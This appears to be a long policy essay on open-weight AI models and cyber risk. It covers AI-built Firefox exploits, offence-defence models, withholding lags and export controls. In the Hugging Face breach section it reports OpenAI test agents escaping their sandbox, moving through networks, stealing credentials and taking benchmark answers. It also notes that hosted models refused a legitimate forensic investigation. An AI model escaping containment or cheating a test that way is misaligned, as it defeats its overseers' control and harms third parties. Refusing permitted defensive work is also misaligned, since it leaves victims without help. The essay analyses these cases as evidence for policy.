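The institute's reports also show how quickly reassuring test results can become outdated. On 2 October, based on tests of GLM-5.2, it reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3 had already been available for a month, and on 30 October the institute published very different results for that model.

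### The Firefox experiment

Epoch AI's staff built their file-stealing web page with GLM-5.3 during tests against complete, up-to-date browsers. Mozilla develops Firefox's code in public, so when its programmers repair a flaw, anyone can see the repair before users receive it in the next update. This delay is called the *patch gap*. An attacker who studies the repair may be able to work out what was wrong and attack people who are still waiting for the update. Until recently, this took so much time and expertise that few attackers could do it.

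*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The model used only information that was public when each version came out. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days, with the fastest taking 12 hours. Firefox has around 200 million users, so a criminal who put the same attack on a web page would have had many potential victims.

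Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. That is at least $17,000 for each of the six versions, but most of it was a one-off expense. Someone who already had the working set-up would pay only about $1,000 for a seventh version. The initial cost would deter most amateurs but not a successful criminal gang, and it would no longer be a barrier if someone published a similar set-up.

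Epoch spent around another $100,000 trying the same approach on Google's Chrome browser and failed. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger model might succeed, but the failure suggests that good defences still make a large difference. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in its 27 October update, so future attacks of this kind should be harder.

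The experiment is strong evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do, but weaker evidence about open weights in particular, because Epoch paid to use the model through hosted services, including Z.AI's own. None of these services refused the work or applied any safeguard, though the companies running them were in a position to watch for this kind of activity. Those companies could improve their monitoring, but they can't monitor copies that people run privately.

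### Black October

In the second half of October, people disclosed so many serious flaws and attacks that some security experts began calling the month "Black October". *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes growing fears of a "hackpocalypse" in which criminals use AI to take down large parts of the internet. The most alarming disclosure was of two roughly ten-year-old flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites.

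Much of Black October consisted of people finding flaws, which is not in itself harmful. Lake (2026), in *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'*, reports that researchers found the PHP flaws with help from AI models. Participants in Project Glasswing, which uses a hosted model, had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, about four times as many as Z.AI reported for its own models. Companies may count flaws differently, but these figures give no reason to credit the wave of discoveries mainly to open-weight models.

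The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had seen no attacks using the PHP flaws when it first commented on them. Five days later, on 26 October, it added them to its list of flaws that attackers were using and gave civilian federal agencies three days to repair their systems. This fits Chmura's forecast, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was responsible. SecurityWeek's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that in August attackers began using a critical flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code, about two days after its disclosure. GitLab had repaired that flaw on 17 August, when Z.AI was still withholding GLM-5.3's weights, so attackers could evidently move this fast without downloading the weights.

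The confirmed damage from the PHP flaws was much smaller than people had feared. International Business Times UK's *'Black October' Alert* (2026) reports emergency repairs, government warnings and temporary website outages. The repairs disrupted work even where no attack succeeded, because staff had to drop other tasks to make them quickly.

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals in late October amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert cautions that crypto has a very long history of hacks, so its losses are weak evidence that newly found flaws are causing new harm to society.

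Partners of two ransomware groups, which steal or lock up data and demand payment, used AI in a campaign that targeted an estimated 62 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). The AI carried out the intrusions, and a person reviewed each step. The criminals reached commercial models through OpenRouter, an online service that gives access to many companies' models, rather than running a model on their own machines. The case shows that AI can help criminals at scale, but they could have run the same campaign even if no company had ever published a model for download, as long as a suitable hosted model was available.

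Two other cases link open technology to actual attacks. In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. An agent is software that lets a model take actions. People can connect an open-source agent to a hosted model, so the report doesn't show that the attackers used an open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute cites a clearer example, in which attackers put open-weight models on hijacked cloud computers. This confirms that some attackers run such models themselves, but it doesn't show that they did more damage than they would have with other tools.

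### Would an open Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

A few weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert argued that the April warnings had been wrong. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that was supposed to make Mythos so dangerous, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He claimed that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but as "an acceleration" rather than a sudden change in the kind of risk. In his view, people who feared open models had made a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm and were likely to be proved wrong.

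On 30 October he partly revised this argument. He still largely stood by it, but said he was nervous about it and should have been clearer about what "fine" meant. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a collapse.

Lambert has a good case against the most dramatic forecast, because criminals and hostile states could obtain a model close to Mythos and the disaster that Wiblin predicted did not follow at once. But defenders had nearly five months between the announcement of Mythos and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and they used that time to look for flaws. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had it before that work was done. The fairly calm September may therefore be partly a result of withholding Mythos, so it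 can't show that withholding it was unnecessary.

Lambert may be right that society will cope, but the release can still burden other people, who may reasonably object. If a company's choice forces millions of people to repair their systems faster, the calculation of marginal risk should include those repairs, along with any benefits to defenders.

The period since the release is also short. By 5 December, GLM-5.3 had been available to download for about 14 weeks, and there was no known case of anyone using it to cause mass harm. If its release had created a 10% chance per year of a catastrophic attack, there would still have been a 97% chance of seeing none in those 14 weeks. Even at 50% per year, that chance would have been about 83%. The experience so far is therefore strong evidence against predictions of immediate collapse, but very weak evidence against a serious risk that takes longer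 to appear. Criminals may need time to build a new model into their operations, and victims often discover a break-in months later.

Investigators also have trouble working out which model an attacker used, because a finished exploit usually carries no trace of the model that wrote it. Companies can report misuse of the models they host, but Z.AI has no records of copies that run elsewhere. Hosted models will therefore make up a larger share of known cases than of actual attacks. The ransomware campaign came to light because the criminals had left their own files exposed on the internet, and investigators can't count on other attackers making that mistake.

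Even with perfect attribution, the effect of open weights would be hard to isolate, because hosted models were improving and spreading at the same time. If attacks rise during the coming year, GLM-5.3 might have caused the increase, or the criminals might have managed just as well with a hosted model. Nobody can measure the release's marginal risk directly, because there is no comparable world without it. Researchers could learn more from a large number of seized or exposed criminal computers, which would show how often attackers run open-weight models and what they did before those models were available.

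### Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, introduced its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in late October, it said it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It did so partly by removing hacking material from the training data, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Z.AI had instead delayed its weights by two weeks. Both companies support open release, yet both treated hacking as an ability that needed special care.

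Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own services immediately, and the company promised the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check its results until then. The model may also still have considerable hacking ability after the reduction. Ament and colleagues looked at Moonshot's early scores and thought the model might be better than GLM-5.3 at the kind of work in the Firefox experiment. A developer can reduce a model's hacking ability and still publish the most capable open-weight hacking model so far.

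## Does equal access favour defenders or attackers?

Open release can leave a hospital safer or more exposed, depending on the *offence-defence balance*, which is whether a given spread of capability helps attackers or defenders more. The premise that defence will not fully offset the harm is much weaker where the balance favours defenders.

### What sets the balance

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics borrowed an argument from computer security. They said that attackers could build such a model anyway, and that defenders had to study the threat to prepare for it. Two master's students built and published a copy to show that withholding GPT-2 was futile. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines why the argument works for software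 flaws and whether it also works for AI.

Disclosing flaws works for software because programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to everyone. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects few people.

Without those conditions, publication can do more harm than good. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge design helps someone make a bomb without helping anyone build a better shelter.

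Publication most helps people with enough skill to use the knowledge but not enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that published weights especially help people who cannot afford to train a model.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that openness brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security. They expected AI misuse to exploit social habits that are hard to patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. But the most visible danger of 2026 appeared in software, where they thought defenders were best placed. A researcher who discloses a software flaw usually warns the software's maker first, whereas a developer who publishes the weights of a model that finds flaws gives everyone, on the same day, the means to find thousands. Z.AI's two-week delay gave software makers only a little advance warning.

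The number of weak points matters too. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) describes attackers' traditional advantage as needing to succeed only once, while defenders must protect everything. If a hospital has 100 entry points and secures each with 99% reliability, there is a 63% chance that at least one is open. The advantage is smaller once the attacker is inside. An attack that needs five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, works only about a third of the time, and a defender who notices any one step may be able to stop the rest.

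### When both sides invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when attackers and defenders both gain resources. Their simplest example is a border wall. Half a wall is nearly useless because invaders can go around it, so a defender that doubles its spending and completes the wall gains far more than twice the protection. Allan Dafoe also co-wrote the other paper discussed in this section, so the two are not independent views.

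They applied similar reasoning to software. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, attackers find *A* of them at random and defenders find *D*. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed, so on average:

usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, attackers have about 9 they can use because defenders missed them. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort by both helps attackers. Later, defenders have found most of the flaws, so extra effort by both leaves attackers with fewer to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected better automated tools to favour attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run.

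They also noted that the balance shifts towards defenders if both sides tend to find the same flaws. This is a good argument for equal access, since a defender who runs the same model as the attacker is more likely to find the flaws the attacker would find.

The defenders' long-run advantage is not guaranteed. The formula assumes a fixed stock of flaws, but programmers keep adding new ones, and Withers argues that complex software contains an effectively inexhaustible supply under present methods. Searching also costs money. Each of Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000. At that price, a company would spend $500,000 to check 500 programs, while a thief could pick just one. Defenders of widely used software fare better, because one search by Mozilla can protect every Firefox user.

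For a hospital, the most important factor missing from the formula is time. The formula assumes a flaw is harmless as soon as a defender finds it, but the hospital stays exposed until someone installs the repair.

### A week or a year to repair

The next example adds that delay, again with invented numbers. Suppose that attackers and defenders each take two years on average to find a particular flaw, and that an AI model halves this to one year for whoever has it. One system receives the repair a week after defenders find the flaw, and another receives it a year after. If *a* and *d* are the yearly rates at which attackers and defenders find the flaw, and *R* is the repair delay in years, then:

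chance that attackers find the flaw before the repair is in place = 1 − e^(−*aR*) × *d* ÷ (*a* + *d*)

| Who has the AI | Repair takes a week | Repair takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 70% |
| Defenders only | 34% | 60% |
| Both sides | 51% | 82% |
| Attackers only | 67% | 88% |

Giving the AI to both sides hardly changes the risk to the system whose owners repair it within a week. The risk to the system with slower repairs rises from 70% to 82%, because the AI speeds up discovery but not the installation of repairs.

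The effect on the slow system depends partly on the kind of harm. When both sides have the AI, defenders find flaws sooner as well, so the average time attackers can use a flaw falls from about 19 months to 14 in the slow system, and from 12 months to 6 in the fast one. The slow system is worse off if a single break-in does the damage, as when a thief copies medical records, but it may be better off if the damage depends on how long the attackers have access.

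The example understates one risk to systems that are updated slowly. Attackers can also learn from published repairs, as Epoch's Firefox experiment showed, so an organisation that takes a year to install a repair gives attackers a year to learn from it.

Most organisations fall between these two cases. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, the telecoms company Verizon found in its 2026 report on data breaches that the median time to repair a flaw fully had risen from 32 days to 43. Organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US government listed as being used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. AI was probably not the main cause, since the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

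The surge therefore reached organisations that were already falling behind. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before, and that some programmes for reporting flaws have closed because they received too many reports to handle. AI can help programmers fix flaws, but a hospital must still check that an update won't disrupt the machines its patients depend on.

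### The Hugging Face breach

Supporters of open models have a strong example from July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that runs a website where people share open models and datasets. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate after hosted models refused to help.

To test how well its models could attack software, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype on the ExploitGym test with many of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through a program called Artifactory. OpenAI (2026) later explained that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to move through the company's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.

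OpenAI had an early warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Once online, the agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reports that they set up a base through a connection that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured. They then gave Hugging Face a dataset designed to run commands on the computer that processed it. From there they collected passwords and other credentials, spread through several internal systems over a weekend, and took the test solutions from Hugging Face's main database.

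Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in. The company then had to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried leading hosted models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

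The team switched to Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, which kept the stolen credentials in the log away from outside companies. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but saw no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets.

Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were. OpenAI then accepted Hugging Face into a programme that lets approved defenders use its models for security work. It also took the prototype out of use.

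### How far the case generalises

The breach shows that keeping a model private does not make it safe. The prototype helped attack another company even though its weights had never left OpenAI. Ten months earlier, Withers had treated attacks carried out entirely by AI as a future possibility. The breach also shows that a safeguard can fail defenders at the worst moment.

The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence that defenders need open models as powerful as the attackers' own. GLM-5.2 was less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was good enough because reading a log is easier than breaking into a company. Hugging Face's main difficulty was permission, which a hosted service can grant in advance to defenders it has checked. However, some victims will not have applied, and others will not want to send their secrets to an outside company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready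 on their own computers before an attack, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim, with AI specialists, powerful computers and staff who could close the hole quickly. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

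In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it did not refuse, and a criminal would value it for the same reason.

The agents were looking for test answers, so the episode reveals little about what a hostile group with the same abilities could have destroyed that weekend. One company's experience also can't show how often open models help victims compared with attackers. Hugging Face had good reason to publicise its success, but a criminal who uses GLM-5.2 successfully will probably keep quiet.

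### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, eight days after its disclosure, Hugging Face co-signed an industry letter in favour of open models. The letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to detect and respond to threats. It also argues that open models let many teams find and repair flaws.

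The invented example supports the first of these claims. Once attackers have the AI, giving it to defenders as well lowers the risk from 67% to 51% for the fast system and from 88% to 82% for the slow one. But if attackers do not yet have anything as good, a developer could offer a new model only to defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In the example, publishing it to everyone instead would raise the risk from 34% to 51% for the fast system and from 60% to 82% for the slow one.

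Dario Amodei replied within days in a statement that Anthropic published. He agreed with much of the letter and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. But he rejected the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, he feared that capable models might help people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials. Defence, he said, would take years even in a best case such as Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply covid-19 vaccines.

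Both sides had commercial interests, since Anthropic sells hosted models and many of the signatories build or distribute open models or supply chips for them. The two sides also partly addressed different questions. The letter's claim about comparable models concerns computer security and does not mention biology. Amodei was right that success in one field would not show that defenders have the advantage in the other.

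Covid-19 supports his point about slow defence. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first widely used vaccines in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and much of the world waited far longer for doses. Designing a vaccine can be quick, but an AI model cannot easily shorten the time needed to test, manufacture and deliver it. Vaccines also have to be given to people one by one, so they take longer to distribute than a browser update.

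The evidence for fast attacks is less complete, because the largest laboratory trial found no dramatic benefit to novices and the models it used are now old. Amodei wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but estimating the harm also requires knowing how quickly society could respond.

### Buterin's defensive programme

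Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, wants to shift the balance towards defenders. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* he proposed *d/acc*, or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone much new power to attack. The idea resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin puts more weight on defences that don't need a central authority to decide who is dangerous. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that societies with natural protection, such as those on islands, find it easier to be free and open than societies on an exposed plain.

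For biology, Buterin favours measures such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines. Unlike vaccines, air filters work against germs that nobody has identified yet, so people can install them before an attack. For computing, he favours software that programmers can prove free of certain kinds of flaw, which removes those flaws before either side can search for them.

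To make wide release safe, such defences would have to be deployed on a very large scale before the dangerous capability is released. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak keeps growing until protective measures prevent more than two-thirds of infections. Cleaner air in a few well-funded offices would not achieve that. Similarly, provably secure new software would not protect a hospital that still runs a scanner on a 15-year-old operating system.

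Buterin's optimism rests partly on problems that people have solved, such as smog and damage to the ozone layer. People had years to notice and respond to those problems, but an engineered pandemic might leave them only weeks. Buterin is the most prominent advocate of defensive technology, but he also thinks that people may sometimes need to slow dangerous technology. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) discusses legal liability and an emergency means of sharply reducing the world's AI computing power for a year or two.

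### Societal adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, defines adaptation as reducing the harm that society can expect once a given AI capability has spread to a given extent. The paper argues that controlling who has a capability becomes harder as more developers can build it, so society also needs ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy the damage.

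Criminals have faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone to obtain money. Tougher penalties might deter some of them. A company can defend itself by requiring staff to call back on a known number before they pay, and a bank or insurer can cover the loss afterwards. These measures don't require anyone to withhold a voice model, and together they might make its release tolerable.

Remedies help much less when the harm is mass death, because nobody can compensate the dead. Society would have to adapt to biological misuse almost entirely by preventing attacks and containing outbreaks, so these defences would need to work before the first serious attempt. With most cybercrime, society can tolerate some failures and learn from them.

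The invented example also gives a rough target for computer security. If AI doubles the speed at which both sides find flaws, the slow system has to cut its repair time from a year to six months to keep its risk at 70%, and halve it again with each further doubling. Automatic updates could achieve this for a laptop, but a hospital whose equipment no longer receives updates would have to replace it or disconnect it from the network, and either would cost money.

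## How long does withholding a model keep its capability scarce?

Withholding a capable model can give hospitals and software makers some of the time they need to prepare for stronger attackers. For hacking ability, recent evidence suggests that another developer publishes an equally good model some months later. Critics usually argue that withholding is pointless because such a release will come soon, and the students who copied GPT-2 in 2019 wanted to prove this. The value of withholding depends on how long the delay is, who has to wait, and what people do in the meantime.

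### The open-closed lag

The *open-closed lag* is how many months the best open-weight models are behind the best hosted ones on a given ability. Testers measure it by giving many models the same tasks, finding the earliest hosted model that did as well as a new open one, and counting the months between the two releases.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 4 to 7 months behind hosted models of similar hacking ability. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

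The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. The easiest need only a technical background, and the hardest eight need at least ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack alone. One network has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the results on short tasks because it has only a few such networks.

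Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. It uses an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits. On this index, GLM-5.3 was about level with the best hosted models of January or February. But AISI and CAISI had already placed the weaker GLM-5.2 at that level, and CAISI later put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind. The choice of tests can evidently shift the estimate by a few months. AISI's finding that the lag has shrunk is more credible than a comparison between different testers would be, because AISI made both measurements. However, it has not published the results for individual models behind the 2025 range.

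The lag also grows between releases. If GLM-5.2 was four months behind when Z.AI published it, it was more than six months behind by the end of August, when GLM-5.3 replaced it.

These figures measure how old an ability is when it reaches open models, but they can't be used to predict how long the newest hosted model will stay ahead, especially after a sudden advance. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. An open model following that trend four months behind would have needed about 11 months to catch up, but GLM-5.3 came close in under five months in Anthropic's comparison of working attacks.

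### From test scores to practical use

An attacker may have to wait longer than the test scores suggest. Some tests are public, so the answers may have been in a model's training data. On CAISI's own private software-engineering test, GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than Opus 4.6. AISI's simulated networks also had no defenders. Running a model is also harder than downloading it. GLM-5.2 takes up 1.5 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, whose weights it published in July.

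For some attackers, though, the lag understates how much a release adds. A criminal whom the best hosted models refuse to help never had full use of them, so the release should be compared with what that criminal could use before. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with ten exploit-building tasks, the model refused none of them. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack would cost $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

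Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate of the lag for biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and it answered more often and in more detail than American models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the test shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards, but not that it is more capable.

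OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the closest available evidence on how far open models lag in biology. Its tests gave mixed results on whether an altered version of gpt-oss matched o3, a hosted model about four months older. For general ability, Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. If the lag in biology is at all similar, open models long ago surpassed the models used in the 2025 laboratory trial.

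### Five small steps

The argument that someone else will publish is a claim about marginal risk, but it covers only part of the six-step assessment that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024. For GLM-5.3, the threat might be criminals who turn newly published fixes into attacks. The existing risk includes what they could already do with GLM-5.2 or a hosted model, and the existing defences include automatic updates. Ament and colleagues provided evidence of added risk when GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox this way. Mozilla could defend against such attacks by shortening the time between publishing a fix and sending it to users. Whether and when another company would have published an equally good model matters only in the last step, where the analyst states the assumptions.

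The method can also miss how small increases accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues warned. In an invented example, the yearly chance of a very serious attack starts at 1%. Five developers then publish models two months apart, each raising the chance by a fifth.

| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.20% | 0.20 points | 0.20 points |
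| Second | 1.44% | 0.24 points | 0.44 points |
| Third | 1.73% | 0.29 points | 0.73 points |
| Fourth | 2.07% | 0.35 points | 1.07 points |
| Fifth | 2.49% | 0.41 points | 1.49 points |

No developer adds even half a percentage point, but together they multiply the risk by about two and a half.

The third developer can make its contribution look even smaller by arguing that if it holds its model back, the fourth will publish a stronger one two months later anyway. Withholding would then avoid an extra 0.29 percentage points of yearly risk for only two months, about a 1 in 2,000 chance of an attack. The other developers can reason the same way, but if all five held back, they would avoid a risk of about 1 in 67 every year.

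Both calculations are correct. The smaller number applies to a developer that cannot influence anyone else, and the larger one to a government that could restrict all five, or to developers who could agree among themselves. Only a few companies build open-weight models near the leading edge, so an agreement is conceivable.

Releasing one model can also help others release theirs sooner. In June, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model it had built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A developer's own releases may therefore have helped create the rival models it cites as proof that restraint is useless.

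### Who has to wait?

Withholding a model delays some groups more than others. A spy agency might steal the weights or buy access through an intermediary, while a small hospital has to wait until somebody publishes a model it can use. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically and calls it *asymmetric proliferation*.

The model includes sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and a large, scattered population of defenders. While a developer restricts its AI, the sophisticated attackers and the defenders each look for an adequate substitute. If a group finds one at a yearly rate λ, and the AI's usefulness to that group is *q*, then publishing the AI immediately adds the following to the group's expected capability at time *t*:

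added capability = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

Releasing a model adds little for people who would probably have found a substitute by then. Commey sets λ, the yearly rate at which a group finds substitutes, at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year, 39% of the sophisticated attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it then adds more for defenders. Opportunistic attackers would also gain almost all of its usefulness, because they have few other ways to get it.

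The main result is that restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access over defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster. This does not show that publishing is better, because a release also adds opportunistic misuse and losses that nobody can reverse. Commey weighs these against the benefits under four policies:

- keeping the AI hosted or otherwise restricted;
- giving it to selected defenders first and publishing it later;
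- publishing it with safeguards, which skilled users can remove but which still deter casual misuse;
- publishing it with minimal restrictions.

With Commey's illustrative numbers, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of about 1.7 years and then publish the model with safeguards. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, ahead of continued restriction. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, immediate release with safeguards is best in 43.6%, defenders first in 31.3%, restriction in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Restriction's share rose to 32.3% with wider ranges and fell to 7.7% with narrower ones.

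Commey says the model's most consequential structural assumption is its ranking of the policies' benefits. Commey assumes that, apart from security, restriction brings the smallest benefits and minimally restricted release the largest. The calculations vary the size of these differences but never reverse the order. Someone who thinks most people get more from a well-run hosted service than from weights they cannot run would start from a different ranking.

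The assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently is also weak, particularly when it is used to answer the argument that someone else will publish. When another company publishes an equally good model, both groups can download it on the same day, so attackers gain a head start only through theft, purchased access and other private routes. Commey acknowledges that nobody has measured how long either group takes to find a substitute, and that the lag between open and closed models is not a measure of that time.

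### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

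Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. The models had been offline for 18 days.

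Lawfare describes GLM-5.2 as the market's response to the order and says Z.AI released it the next day, but CAISI gives the release date as 16 June. According to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, Z.AI gave the model to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June, which explains the difference.

Z.AI could hardly have built GLM-5.2 in the few days after the order, and the model did not replace what Anthropic had switched off. In CAISI's tests of exploit-building, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 57% for the earlier Mythos Preview. The order therefore kept the strongest hacking ability scarce for 18 days, but it withheld that ability from defenders as well as attackers, including the American defenders who had been using it. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the order also helped Chinese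 developers and showed foreign customers that Washington could turn American AI off. A hospital outside the United States now has another reason to want its own copy of a model, which no government can switch off.

### Export controls after publication

The order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models itself. Once a developer has published the weights, there is no central service to switch off.

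The Biden administration's export rule controlled the weights of closed models but not open ones, according to an article on the national-security site Just Security. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule before companies had to comply. The article argues that controls on open models would not fully stop their spread, and might hold back innovation and American influence. It recommends that policymakers assess each model's risk and choose a suitable way to release it. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary process for reviewing some hosted models' hacking ability did not cover open models.

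Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that governments can still reduce the risks of open models at the right "chokepoints", the most obvious being advanced chips. Commey points out that restricting chips may slow the training of future models, though it cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. Fewer chips would also make the largest open models harder to run at scale, but that would do little to stop a criminal who can rent enough computing power for about $50 to run one long attack.

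Governments can also put pressure on developers. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (July 2026) expected the United States to add some Chinese technology companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to them. A listing could make a company's next model harder to build, but it would not affect copies of models the company had already released. Uren also reported that China was apparently considering export restrictions, including on open-weight models. Those could be much more effective, because the Chinese government can stop Z.AI, Moonshot or DeepSeek before they release a model.

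### What a delay of some months buys

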